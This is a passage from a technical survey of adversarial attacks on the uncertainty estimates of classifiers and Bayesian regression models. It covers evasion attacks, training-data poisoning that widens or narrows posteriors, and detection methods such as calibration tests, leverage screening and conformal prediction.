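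The next experiment tested two attacks meant to raise the entropy of the predictions for digits and lower it for letters. The first moves the ten class probabilities towards chosen values, which are 0.1 each for digits. The second minimises the KL divergence from a target, which is uniform for digits and puts all the probability on one class for letters. The two attacks did about equally well on letters, and the second did better on digits.

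An attack with a budget of ε = 0.5 in Euclidean distance raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy barely distinguished them from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this budget spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each by less than 2% of the range. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but at ε = 0.5 that attack also removed most of the difference.

To test how this would affect a system that filters by uncertainty, Arce and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept the images with the lowest entropy and measured accuracy on them. The model is always wrong about letters, so a perfect filter that keeps half the images would keep only digits and give the model's normal accuracy, while one that chose at random would give about half that. After the attack, accuracy dropped sharply at every threshold.

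The uniform target did not require the label to stay the same. It gives every digit equal probability, and the objective does not penalise the attacker if another digit becomes more probable than the correct one. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changed labels rather than worse filtering. Accuracy on all the images, with none filtered out, would help to separate the two because it does not depend on the order of the images. If the reported drop also appears there, the attack must have changed some labels.

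The experiment also measured only total entropy. It shows that an attacker can make a Bayesian classifier's predictions flatter, but not whether the predictions varied more across posterior draws or became less confident in every draw.

### Attacks that keep every label

Galil and El-Yaniv had already built label protection into their attack in 2021. It aims to make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For each image, the attacker does the following:

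1. Compute whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's confidence in its current label.
2. If the label is correct, change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, do the reverse.
3. If the label changes, halve the amount and try again, up to 15 times. If that fails, leave the image alone.

The attack was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In one test, the attacker could get only labels from the target model, a ResNet-50 network, and used ten other networks of the same type to find the direction in which to change each image. No colour value changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 76.01% before and after the attack.

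To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv ranked the predictions by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident ones at every cut-off, and averaged these error rates. The average rose from 7.0% to 43.7%. Ranking the predictions at random would have given about 24%, so a user who trusted the model's confidence would have done worse than one who ignored it. The damage was greater when the attacker knew the model completely. For the EfficientNet network, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

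Averaging over several networks helped only a little. For an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, the same measure rose from 6.4% to 27.9% when the attacker used networks of the same type, and to 18.2% when the attacker used other types. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a Bayesian network with little compute by averaging predictions made with random parts of a network switched off. For one network with 30 such predictions, the measure rose from 8.6% to 18.9%.

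These figures combine the effects of lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones, so they do not show what either achieves alone. The attack also requires the true label of every image. An attacker who only wants to trigger deferrals does not need the labels and can lower confidence on every image. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest a version for regression that would raise the variance of an ensemble's outputs where the error is small and lower it where the error is large. They did not test it, and it includes no constraint to keep the mean fixed.

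Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested the lowering of confidence separately. Their underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the two highest class probabilities and accepts a change to the image only if the label stays the same. The attacker doesn't know the model but can submit altered images and read off the probabilities. They used small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), pictures of objects (Caltech-101) and German traffic signs, and attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model:

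| Images | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Caltech-101 | Vision transformer | 96.1% | 82.5% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% |

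The attack needed between 74 and 334 queries per image on average. That is a practical number if the model returns its probabilities to any user, but an outsider who sees only labels could not run this attack directly.

Confidence was easier to lower than to raise in these tests, as in the digit experiment. Starting from images on which the ResNet-50 was about 90% confident, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower the confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. For images at 80%, they needed 6.5 queries to lower it by ten points and 9.8 to raise it by the same amount.

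Part of this difference comes from the percentage scale. Near 100%, a large change in a classifier's raw scores makes little difference to the probability. In log-odds, which are closer to the raw scores, going from 80% up to 90% is 1.5 times as far as going down to 70%, and it also took 1.5 times as many queries. But the scale cannot be the whole explanation. Going from 90% up to 99% is three times as far as going down to 80%, yet the attack took over four times as many queries, and for the vision transformer it took 44 times as many (884 against 20).

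The label may change when an attacker prepares an image on one model and uses it on another. Obadinma and colleagues built attacks on the vision transformer and tested them on a combined model that averages the transformer's predictions with another model's. Average confidence fell from 92.0% to 70.8% with the query-based attack and to 63.7% with one that used the transformer's gradients. They also report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It rose from 0.028 to 0.091 with the query-based attack and to 0.048 with the gradient-based one. This error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so accuracy must have been at least 89% before the attacks, at most 80% under the query-based attack, and at most 69% under the gradient-based one. The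 attacks made the combined model less confident, but they also changed many of its labels, so monitoring accuracy could have revealed the attacks.

### Two ways of measuring low confidence

An attack that aims only to close the gap between the top two classes stops at a prediction like the second row of the digit table. This helps explain why the average confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed above 40%, when a flat prediction over 100 classes would have a confidence of 1%. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as the accounts in a payment system, partly by their connections. The attacker adds or removes connections instead of changing pixels.

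Changing a single connection can have a large effect, so the label is hard to preserve. When the top two classes are nearly level, the next change may flip the label and end the attack. Dang and colleagues found that many attempts to lower confidence failed before making any change, mostly on predictions with around 55% confidence. They replaced the gap between the top two classes with the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which flattens the probabilities of all classes at once. Their search also prioritizes connections that are unlikely to flip the label, tries to restore the label if it flips, and follows several candidate sequences of changes in parallel. With these additions, their white-box attack substantially increased the calibration error while preserving accuracy.

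Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models, and models with more classes, are more vulnerable. There is a simple arithmetical reason to expect this. The top class among K must have a probability above 1/K, so average confidence can fall below the accuracy by at most

accuracy − 1/K.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, this limit is 40 percentage points with two classes and 89 with a hundred.

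In one of their examples, a fraudster connects an account to both honest and fraudulent users. The account's fraud score might drop from 99% to 60%, too low for the system to act automatically, although the label is still "fraud". These figures are illustrative. This differs from a fixed-mean attack because the score for a yes/no outcome is its mean. The variance rises 24-fold, from 0.0099 to 0.24, only because the mean has moved.

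### Uncertainty created by the model's owner

The attackers so far have been outsiders who alter an input, but in *Confidential Guardian*, described earlier, the attacker is the institution that owns the model. The paper's main example is a lender that wants to turn away a certain group. Openly rejecting these applicants could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model give low-confidence predictions for them. The applicants then face long reviews or extra demands, and many give up, so the regulator sees fewer rejections.

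The paper proves that an owner can always do this with an ordinary feed-forward network. The owner chooses a region of inputs, for example a range of values for certain features, and adds neurons that respond only inside it. These neurons add fixed amounts to the class scores there and leave every other prediction exactly as it was. Fine control over the confidence takes many extra neurons, so the paper also gives a practical method called Mirage, which changes the training objective instead. Outside the region the model trains normally. Inside it, the objective is the KL divergence between the prediction and a target that gives the correct class

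t + (1 − t)/K

and every other class (1 − t)/K. The tilt t is a number between 0 and 1 that the owner chooses.

With ten classes and t = 0.1, the target is the last row of the digit table, with 0.19 for the right class and 0.09 for each of the others. For a lender with two classes, it is 55% for the right class and 45% for the other. A model that withholds its answer below 80% confidence would then give no decision for anyone in the region, but an auditor who made it output labels anyway would find them mostly correct. The uniform target in the digit experiment lacked this tilt towards the right class. An outside attacker could use a similar target, tilted towards the label the model already gives.

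The owner has advantages over an outsider: the change is permanent, applies to everyone in the region and needs no search for each case, and the owner knows the correct labels in the training data. This makes the threat more technically plausible than an attack on individual inputs, but it requires a dishonest institution, so an analyst who trusts the model's owner can set it aside.

### Attacks that lower uncertainty

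Some attacks instead aim to make a model too confident. The first of these were used to hide wrong answers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that caught 96% of altered images by measuring the variance of a network's predictions under dropout. A later attack lowered that variance as well as changing the label, and it got past the defence 98% of the time, although it had to change the images a lot.

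In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) made models confident about images unlike their training data. They trained networks on photographs of ten kinds of object and showed them pictures of house numbers. One model, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, rejected 90% of these pictures for low confidence, but only 2% after small changes to the pictures. For another model with a Gaussian process, rejections fell from 95% to 81% on the same pictures, but from 69% to 1% when it was trained on digits and shown letters. So lowering uncertainty is not always hard, and the difficulty depends on both the model and the data.

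Ledda and colleagues treat both raising and lowering uncertainty as attacks, whether or not the label is right. Raising uncertainty makes people disregard a system or spend time checking it, as when a doctor has to re-examine scans the model had read well. Lowering it makes them trust predictions they should check. They tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, on photographs, with dropout networks and ensembles of five networks. One attack directly minimises the variance among the individual predictions, and it did so without reducing accuracy. Ensembles were the easiest to manipulate. At the largest budget, every attack reduced their variance to around one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout.

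Reversing the sign of this objective would raise the disagreement among the draws, which is the closest a classifier comes to a fixed-mean variance attack. Ledda and colleagues left that to future work. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) states that, apart from the same group's earlier work, research on such attacks had relied on models that make a single prediction and so have no draws to compare. That statement overlooks Galil and El-Yaniv, who attacked ensembles and dropout networks, although they scored these by average confidence or total entropy, neither of which isolates disagreement. Apparently no one has published a test of an attack that increases the disagreement without changing the averaged class probabilities.

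## Widening the posterior by deleting or duplicating training records

An attacker can widen a model's predictions, even for ordinary inputs, by deleting and duplicating training records, because the model estimates both its coefficients and its noise from the altered data. The published variance experiments were designed only to inflate the posterior variance of a single regression coefficient, which can grow many times over while the predictions hardly widen. Figures given without a named study are calculated from the formulas.

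### How weights change the variance

Under the weights introduced earlier, Bayes' rule raises each record's likelihood to the power of its weight:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p₁(θ)^w₁ × p₂(θ)^w₂ × … × pₙ(θ)^wₙ

Here pᵢ(θ) is the probability of record i under the parameter values θ. A deleted record has weight 0, so it contributes a factor of 1 and has no influence. A record with weight 3 counts as three independent cases.

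Linear regression with an unknown noise variance still has an exact solution under these weights. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, Naveiro and colleagues derive

Λ = Λ₀ + X'WX

μ = Λ⁻¹(Λ₀μ₀ + X'WY)

a = a₀ + ½Σwᵢ

b = b₀ + ½(μ₀'Λ₀μ₀ + Y'WY − μ'Λμ).

The predictive variance at an input x is still [b/(a − 1)] × (1 + x'Λ⁻¹x). An evasion attack can change only the second factor, but poisoning changes both. With a weak prior and plenty of data, b/(a − 1) is close to the weighted average squared gap between the outcomes and the fitted line. The attacker can raise this average by deleting records near the line and copying records far from it. If the copied records lie equally far above and below the line at similar inputs, their pulls on the line cancel and the predictive mean hardly moves.

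An attacker who falsifies the evidence given to a trained model may be unable to widen its predictions. *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024) studies a model that predicts some normally distributed quantities from observed values of others. Altering the observed values changes the means of the predictions but not their covariance, as with false readings in a Gaussian process. Altering the training records can change the covariance because the model learns it from them.

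How far the noise variance can rise depends on the residuals. Suppose they follow a normal distribution and the attacker may add at most one copy of each record. The best mix of deletions and copies then gives:

| Budget, as a share of the records | Noise variance multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.31 |
| 23% | 1.48 |
| 50% | 2.05 |

These factors do not depend on the size of the training set, so more data does not help against an attacker who can change a fixed share of it, although the attacker must make more changes to reach the same factor. With 700 records, the attacker needs about 160 changes to reach a factor of 1.48, at which the power-line operator decides differently.

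The attack is easier when the attacker may copy each record more times. For example, if a set of 200 records has one record 2.8 standard deviations above the line and another equally far below it at a similar input, adding eight copies of each raises the noise variance by half.

### Full targets and chosen moments

To choose the weights, Carreau and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from a target posterior to the weighted one. The derivative of this divergence with respect to the weight of record i is

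E[log pᵢ(θ)] under the current posterior − E[log pᵢ(θ)] under the target.

The search therefore lowers the weight of records that fit the current posterior better than the target and raises the weight of records that fit the target better. With fractional weights, the objective is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The attacker must then round the weights to whole numbers, which Carreau and colleagues found damaged the solution more at larger budgets.

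The drawback is that the attacker has to specify a target for every parameter, including those of no interest. In one example, Carreau and colleagues used data from a trial of microcredit among 16,560 Mexican businesses. The attacker wanted the estimated effect on profits to look positive and could delete one record. Deleting an extreme outlier among the treated businesses would have made the estimate much higher, but the search picked another record because removing the outlier would also have moved the posterior for the noise level further from the target. The search deleted the outlier only after the attacker chose a target with a far larger effect.

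Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker list a few functions hⱼ of the parameters and a target value tⱼ for the posterior average of each. With a suitable kernel, their measure of distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy, reduces to

Σ(E[hⱼ(θ)] − tⱼ)².

The derivative of the posterior expectation E[h(θ)] with respect to the weight of record i is the posterior covariance between h(θ) and the record's log-likelihood, log pᵢ(θ). The attacker can estimate this covariance from posterior draws. To attack the variance of a coefficient β₁ with posterior mean m, the attacker sets h(θ) = (β₁ − m)². A typical record becomes less probable as β₁ moves away from m, so the covariance is negative and deleting the record widens the posterior. The attacker's objective is generally not convex, so the search may miss the best attack.

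### Why the second moment has to be centred

An attacker who wants to raise the variance of β₁ to A and keep its mean at m needs two functions on the list. The first is β₁ itself, with target m. For the second, the obvious choice is β₁², whose average is the variance plus the squared mean, so its target is A + m². Let V be the current variance and d the drift of the mean. The objective is then

F_raw = d² + (V − A + 2md + d²)².

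The alternative is (β₁ − m)², with target A, which gives

F_centred = d² + (V − A + d²)².

Both are zero only when V equals A and the mean has not moved. They differ in the term 2md, which lets a shift of the mean away from zero make up for the missing variance.

In Naveiro and colleagues' example, m is about 2, V starts at 0.014 and A is 0.5, so both objectives start at (0.014 − 0.5)², or 0.236. If the mean moves by 0.11 and the variance stays the same, the term 2md is 0.44. This nearly closes the gap of 0.486, and F_raw falls by 94% to about 0.013, while F_centred hardly changes. At the original weights, the part of the raw gradient that moves the mean is about 190 times as large as the part that changes the variance. The raw attack moved the mean in its first step and then stalled, and at every budget the variance ended at or below its original value.

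Centring works here partly because of the units. With V fixed, a small drift raises F_centred only if A − V is below ½, and in this test it is 0.486. If the same coefficient were expressed in units a tenth as large, V would be 1.4 and A would be 50, so moving the mean would lower the objective. An analyst who copies this method should therefore put a large weight on the first term, as in the evasion attack, or measure the coefficient in original standard deviations and choose the weight accordingly.

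### Tests on a single coefficient

Naveiro and colleagues ran the centred attack on a simulated regression with 200 records and two features whose correlation was 0.8. The attacker could make up to 100 changes and add at most one copy of any record. With all 100 changes, search methods that re-estimate the gradient as they change the weights raised the variance of β₁ from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, depending on the method, and kept its mean within about 0.15 of the original. A cruder method, which ranks the records once and changes the top 100, widened the posterior far less and moved the mean.

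The sixteen- to twentyfold increase in variance is large, but the attack had a budget equal to half the sample. Deleting half the records at random would roughly double the variance to 0.028. The estimate also drifts by 0.15, about 1.3 times the coefficient's original standard deviation of about 0.12, which someone who tracks the estimate could notice.

Still, the search did keep the mean closer than careless deletion would. In a regression with a weak prior, suppose an attacker chooses which records to delete without looking at the outcomes and thereby raises a coefficient's variance from V₀ to V₁. The estimate then typically moves by

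√(V₁ − V₀),

because the remaining records determine it less precisely. For the increase in this test, that is about 0.5, more than three times the reported drift. An attacker can widen a posterior by looking only at the inputs, but holding the mean in place takes knowledge of the outcomes.

Correlation between the features mattered less than it does for evasion. At a budget of 80 changes, the attack multiplied the variance by about nine whether the correlation was low or high. High correlation only made the posterior wider to begin with, as the original variance was 0.0057 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.0515 at 0.95. The attack reached the target variance of 0.5 only at a correlation of 0.95, with 90 or more changes.

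Naveiro and colleagues also tried a kernel that compares whole distributions and so needs a full target posterior. With the same budget, it raised the variance to only 0.15. Their target widened the posterior for β₁ but left the covariance between β₁ and β₂ unchanged, which implies a much weaker correlation between the coefficients (−0.13 instead of −0.77). To weaken that correlation, the attacker would have to make the features less correlated, which narrows the posterior for β₁. Reweighting the data therefore cannot produce both changes together, and the correlation instead strengthened to −0.89.

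In an earlier experiment, Carreau and colleagues tried both to widen and to narrow a posterior. They simulated 100 records with one predictor, a slope of 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The first attack aimed to raise the slope's posterior standard deviation to ten times its original 0.048. It doubled the standard deviation with 25 changes and nearly tripled it with 40. The second attack aimed to cut the standard deviation to a tenth of the original and lowered it by about 25%.

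Most of this follows from how the slope's precision is calculated. It is the prior precision plus Σwᵢxᵢ², so the records furthest from zero matter most. Carreau and colleagues found that many of the deleted or copied records were far from zero. If the predictor is normal around zero, deleting the 25 most distant records multiplies the standard deviation by 1.9, and deleting 40 multiplies it by 2.8. Adding one copy of each of the 35 most distant records lowers it by 26%. With at most one extra copy per record, the sum can at most double, so no attack could lower the standard deviation by more than about 29% through this rule, but there is no such limit on how much deletions can raise it.

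The attack that narrowed the posterior also moved the mean of the slope. For the attack that widened it, Carreau and colleagues report the KL divergence and two measures of spread, but not the mean. The fourfold variance is therefore evidence that poisoning can widen a posterior, but not that it can do so without moving the mean.

### Why predictions widen less than coefficients

A coefficient's variance affects a prediction only through the epistemic variance, which is usually a small part of the total variance. In the simulation by Carreau and colleagues, the noise variance is 0.25 and the original variance of the slope is 0.0023. Quadrupling the slope's variance raises the predictive variance by only about 3% for an input one standard deviation from the average.

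The test by Naveiro and colleagues has the same limitation. With 80 changes, the variances of the two coefficients reached 0.13 and 0.11. The coefficient errors have opposite signs and the features tend to rise together, so the errors largely cancel in a typical prediction. The average epistemic variance therefore rises from 0.01 to at most about 0.09. With a noise variance of 1, this widens the average prediction by less than 10%, unless the attack also changed the estimated noise.

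The variance of a coefficient matters more when the decision depends on the coefficient itself. Naveiro and colleagues give an example with 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. A regulator estimates how much more zinc frequently flooded sites have, and might restrict building there if the effect is clearly positive. The estimate was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. To make the interval include zero without moving the estimate, an attacker would have to roughly triple the variance.

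The actual attack moved the mean instead, lowering the estimate to 0.05 by deleting 20 samples. The interval became −0.21 to 0.30, only about 6% wider, which is roughly what one would expect from losing 13% of the data at random. The mean, however, depended on which samples were deleted. A simpler attack scored samples one at a time and deleted the 20 that most strongly supported a flooding effect, which lowered the estimate only to about 0.27.

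### Outliers and the noise variance

The noise variance is much easier to move when the data contain extreme outliers, as the microcredit trial shows. With 20 deletions or copies (0.12% of the data), Carreau and colleagues raised the estimated effect on profits from −4.71 to 6.28. They targeted the mean, but the standard deviation of the effect also fell, from 6.02 to 3.22. In this model, that standard deviation is almost exactly proportional to the noise standard deviation, since 20 changes barely affect the sizes of the treated and untreated groups. The noise variance must therefore have fallen by about 71%.

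This attack reversed the sign of the estimated effect, but for predictions of a single business's profit it was close to a fixed-mean attack that narrows the predictive distribution. Profits varied so much between businesses that the predictive standard deviation was around 390, if the two groups were about equal in size. Twenty changes could have moved either group's predictive mean by less than a tenth of that.

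An attacker could also copy the deleted records instead of removing them. If they account for 71% of the squared residuals, adding one copy of each would raise the noise variance by about 70%, enough to change the power-line operator's decision. If the residuals were normally distributed, adding 20 copies to 16,560 records could raise it by only about 1.4%. An analyst can tell which case applies by calculating the largest few residuals' share of the squared total.

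This vulnerability comes from fitting a normal distribution to data with much heavier tails. A heavier-tailed noise distribution would reduce the outliers' influence on the estimated spread, but poisoning would still be possible.

### What the poisoner has to know

The attacks assume white-box access to the model, but the attacker may need to know the prior only approximately. Carreau and colleagues tested this on 404 records of Boston house prices, with an attacker who wanted to remove the effect of the number of rooms on price. Thirty changes lowered the coefficient from about 3.2 to between 0.5 and 0.9, even when the attacker assumed a different prior from the defender's. With a much stronger prior centred on 3, the coefficient fell only to between 1.4 and 1.6.

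These tests concern the mean. A strong prior on the coefficients should also limit an attack on their variance, because deleting records cannot remove the prior precision Λ₀. It would do little to stop an attacker from inflating the noise variance, which has a separate prior.

Some attackers may also be able to alter the recorded values. Naveiro and colleagues describe an extension to this case, *Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026). It covers a class of models whose posterior has the same form as the prior, so the effect of changing a value has an exact formula.

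If a regression's noise variance is known, false outcomes again change only the mean. If the model estimates the variance, an attacker can raise some outcomes and lower others at similar inputs, which increases the residuals without moving the fitted line. Quadrupling the noise variance requires added errors with a mean square three times the original variance. An attacker who can alter only 5% of the records has to move each of those outcomes by about 7.7 noise standard deviations. Altering every record reduces the average change to 1.7 standard deviations, which is harder to notice in any one record but requires access to the whole data set.

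### Reversing a decision with seven deletions

An attacker who knows how the defender makes decisions does not need a target for the mean or the variance. Let d_A be the action the attacker wants. For every other action d_k, Naveiro and colleagues define the utility gap

g_k(θ) = u(d_k, θ) − u(d_A, θ),

where u is the defender's utility. The defender chooses d_A if the posterior average of every gap is negative. The attacker therefore sets a target of −γ for each average, where γ is a small safety margin, and uses the moment-matching search. For a continuous choice, such as how much stock to order, the target is instead a zero slope of expected utility at the desired order. If utility is strictly concave in the size of the order, that order is then the best one.

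They tested the method on radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. The model gives each county its own average level but pulls these averages towards a common trend, which depends on the uranium in the soil. Measurements in one county can therefore affect predictions in another.

A regulator must decide whether to order work to reduce radon in a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000. Without it, the health cost is 700 times the radon level, up to a cap of 50,000 that no measurement in the survey would have reached. On the original data, the expected health cost is 2,188, so the regulator orders the work.

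The attacker, a developer who wants to avoid the expense, may delete records of homes from any county except Lake. Six deletions left the two options tied, and seven lowered the expected health cost to 1,976, which reversed the decision. The attack missed its safety margin, which would have required a cost of 1,950, but the regulator's choice depends only on whether the cost is above or below 2,000.

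The model predicts the logarithm of the radon level, so the expected health cost depends on both the centre and the spread of the prediction. Ignoring the cap, for given parameters it is

700 × exp(centre + noise variance/2).

Because this cost curves upwards, the curvature test implies that a developer who wants a lower expected cost should *reduce* the variance. Naveiro and colleagues separated the effect of the lower predicted level for Lake County from that of the smaller noise variance by evaluating the cost at the average parameter values, which gives slightly different totals. Calculated this way, the cost fell from 2,165 to 1,947. The lower predicted level accounts for about 173 of the drop, and the smaller noise variance for another 46.

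So roughly four fifths of the effect came from the mean. But the smaller variance may have tipped the decision, since the mean's share of 173 would only have reduced the original 2,188 to 2,015, just above the cost of the work. The smaller variance may also explain why the attack deleted two homes with low radon levels in Carver County, which raised the expected cost there. Readings far below a county's average inflate the noise variance, and all the counties share one estimate of it.

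A fixed-mean attack would have been harder. To lower the expected cost from 2,188 to 2,000 by changing only the variance, the attacker would have to reduce the noise variance of log radon by about 0.18, around four times the reduction from the seven deletions. A firm that sells radon treatment would instead want to raise the expected cost. To make the regulator order work on a home with an expected cost of 1,900, it would need to raise the noise variance by about 0.10. Because the counties share the noise variance, this would also raise the expected cost in every other county and could trigger orders for homes the firm had not targeted.

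## Which checks notice the change, and what can be done about it

Average predictions, root mean squared error and accuracy cannot reveal a fixed-mean variance attack, because none of them uses the variance. A team that compares its predicted variances with real outcomes will usually detect a fourfold increase in variance after about ten attacked cases, but outcomes may come late or never. Until they arrive, the best protection is to screen inputs and verify the suspicious ones. Secrecy about the model appears to be the only published defence that has been tested against an attack meant to hold the mean fixed, and only in one small simulation. Figures below without a named study come from the formulas.

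### Comparing the predicted width with the outcomes

The standardised error of a prediction is

z = (y − m)/s,

where y is the outcome, m the predictive mean and s the predictive standard deviation. If the model's widths are right, z² averages 1. An attack that multiplies the variance by k without moving the mean leaves the real errors as they were, so z² then averages 1/k.

To test for widened predictions, the analyst divides each error by its predicted standard deviation to get z, then sums z² over n cases. If the model has not been attacked and its errors are normal and independent, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum falls below the 5th percentile of that distribution, which is 3.94 for ten cases. If an attack has inflated the predicted variance fourfold, the sum for ten cases falls below this limit about 89% of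 the time.

| Variance multiplied by | Average z² | Coverage of the 95% interval | Attacked cases needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 98.4% | 107 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 99.4% | 38 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 99.99% | 11 |

Attacks that widen the predictions by a small factor are harder to detect. The decisions in the earlier examples change at factors between 1.48 and 2, and an attacker who knows the decision rule can widen the predictions by only that much. The defender may then need more than a hundred outcomes to detect the attack, instead of eleven.

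Many teams only count how often outcomes fall inside the 95% interval. This is a weak test for excess width, because the interval contains nearly all outcomes even without an attack. Even if every outcome falls inside, a team needs 59 cases to show at the 5% level that the interval is too wide. The 50% interval works better, since a fourfold increase in variance raises its coverage from 50% to 82%. A team that checks 18 cases and raises an alarm when 13 or more fall inside this interval will detect such an attack 92% of the time.

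The attack also changes the average negative log-likelihood. Quadrupling the variance of a well-calibrated normal prediction raises it by about 0.32, even though the errors stay the same. But the score also rises when predictions are wrong or too narrow, so an analyst still needs z² to tell which has happened.

Few real models start with an average z² of exactly 1, so the analyst should compare new values with the model's own history. If an overconfident model's z² normally averages 2, an attack that doubles the variance lowers the average to 1 and makes the model look better calibrated. Forecasts that share a cause, such as those of electricity demand in neighbouring districts on the same day, also tend to err together, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent forecasts.

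### When attacked cases are few or have no outcome

The table assumes that the analyst tests only attacked cases. If ten attacked cases are mixed with 990 unattacked ones, a test on all 1,000 raises an alarm about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% with no attack. For a 90% chance of detection, roughly 170 of the 1,000 cases would have to be attacked.

Testing the widest predictions separately is better, because the attack pushes its cases into that group. A well-calibrated model should have an average z² near 1 in that group too. Grouping cases by applicant, supplier or sensor can also bring the attacked cases together, although an analyst who tests many groups needs a stricter limit for each.

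Poisoning can widen every prediction at once, so dilution is less of a problem, but the team has to choose its test data more carefully. If the attacker altered the data before the team split off a test set, that set is also missing records near the fitted line and may contain copies of the outliers, so the inflated widths will look correct. The team should test against outcomes from a source the attacker could not edit, such as outcomes collected after training.

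In some applications the outcomes take years. A lender may not learn whether a ten-year loan was repaid until long after the attacker has benefited. In others, the decision prevents the outcome. When the power-line operator refuses a connection, nobody observes the demand it would have caused. The shop that orders too much stock has better data, because it seldom sells out and can usually record the full demand.

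If a system passes every wide prediction to a person, its automatic record lacks the cases needed for the test. The predictions that remain are narrow and may be perfectly calibrated. Where a mistake would not do too much harm, a team can let the system handle a random share of the wide cases automatically and record the outcomes. But if that share is one in ten, an attack that multiplies the variance by 1.63, enough to trigger deferral in the earlier example, would have to hit about 740 cases before the test had a 90% chance of detecting it.

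### Screening inputs before the outcome is known

An evasion attack on a linear regression has to raise the leverage, x'Λ⁻¹x. In the earlier example with ten training records, the two-unit shift multiplies the total variance by 1.54 but the leverage by about 22, from 0.027 to 0.58. A check on leverage therefore looks far more sensitive than a check on the total variance.

Most of that advantage disappears in practice, because the defender never sees the genuine input and so cannot compute the ratio. The defender sees only a leverage of 0.58 and has to judge whether it is unusual. About 4% of genuine inputs have a leverage at least that high. With constant noise, the total variance is the leverage plus σ², so both quantities rank inputs in the same order, and an alarm for the top 4% of either would flag the same inputs.

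How well the screen works depends mainly on the number of training records per feature. To multiply the variance by k, the attacker needs a leverage of at least (k − 1)σ². Genuine inputs have an average leverage of about pσ²/n, where p is the number of features and n the number of records. The attacked input therefore stands out by a factor of at least

(k − 1)n/p.

For a 1.5-fold attack with two features, this is 2.5 with ten records and 175 with 700. So with 700 records, a leverage check would easily catch the two-unit shift in the earlier example with strongly correlated features, even though a range check on each feature would miss it.

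Real features often have long tails, so some genuine inputs will have very high leverage. An analyst should therefore set the leverage limit from a trusted sample of past inputs rather than by assuming a normal distribution. The screen also misses attacks that move an input to a region where the noise is higher but training data are plentiful. It misses poisoning too, because the inputs it checks are genuine in that case.

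### What to do with a flagged case

The usual response to a suspicious input is to withhold the model's answer and pass the case to a person. If the attacker wanted a delay or a more lenient human decision, flagging the input produces that result. False alarms also add to the reviewers' workload. The review desk in the earlier example can handle 40 of 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 20. If ten inputs a day come from an attacker, a screen that flags all ten and 4% of the honest ones sends the desk about 50 additional cases.

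The response should therefore be to check the input itself. A rating agency that doubts a winery's declared indicators can have a bottle tested, and a lender can ask an employer to confirm an income. If the declared value was false, the system reruns the model on the corrected input and handles the case as usual. The attacker gains little more than a delay, and the agency learns which winery to watch. If the value was true, the wide prediction is justified and a person should handle the case.

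Two calculations reduce the cost of these checks:

- The analyst can replace the flagged case's epistemic variance with a typical value and see whether the decision changes. If it does not, the attacker could not have gained anything from the extra width.
- The analyst can predict each feature from the others and see which one is furthest from its prediction. For a house with a large floor area and very few rooms, one measurement of the floor area may be enough.

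Verification requires a second source of information that the attacker does not control. If there is none, as with a self-reported symptom, the organisation must either accept a wide prediction or limit its effect on the decision.

### Intervals calibrated on held-out cases

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval using held-out cases with known outcomes. In the simplest version, the analyst finds the error that 95% of these cases do not exceed (with a small correction for the sample size), then adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction. Every interval has the same width, so an evasion attack that holds the mean fixed cannot change the interval. The drawback is that the intervals are too narrow for hard cases and too wide for easy ones.

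Other versions divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation, s, so that the width can vary between inputs. The interval is then m ± qs, where m is the predicted mean and q is calculated from the held-out cases. An evasion attack that doubles s for one input doubles its interval, so this version doesn't protect against it. It does protect against a poisoning attack that doubles s everywhere, because the standardised errors on the held-out cases halve, q halves with them, and the intervals keep their original width. This protection requires held-out cases that the attacker could not alter.

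Robust conformal prediction is designed to keep coverage at 95% or more even when someone alters the inputs. This guarantee protects against intervals that are too narrow. A variance attack widens the intervals and raises coverage to 99.99%, so it never violates the guarantee. Methods that secure the guarantee by widening their intervals may even add to the attack's effect.

### Protecting features, reducing correlation and keeping secrets

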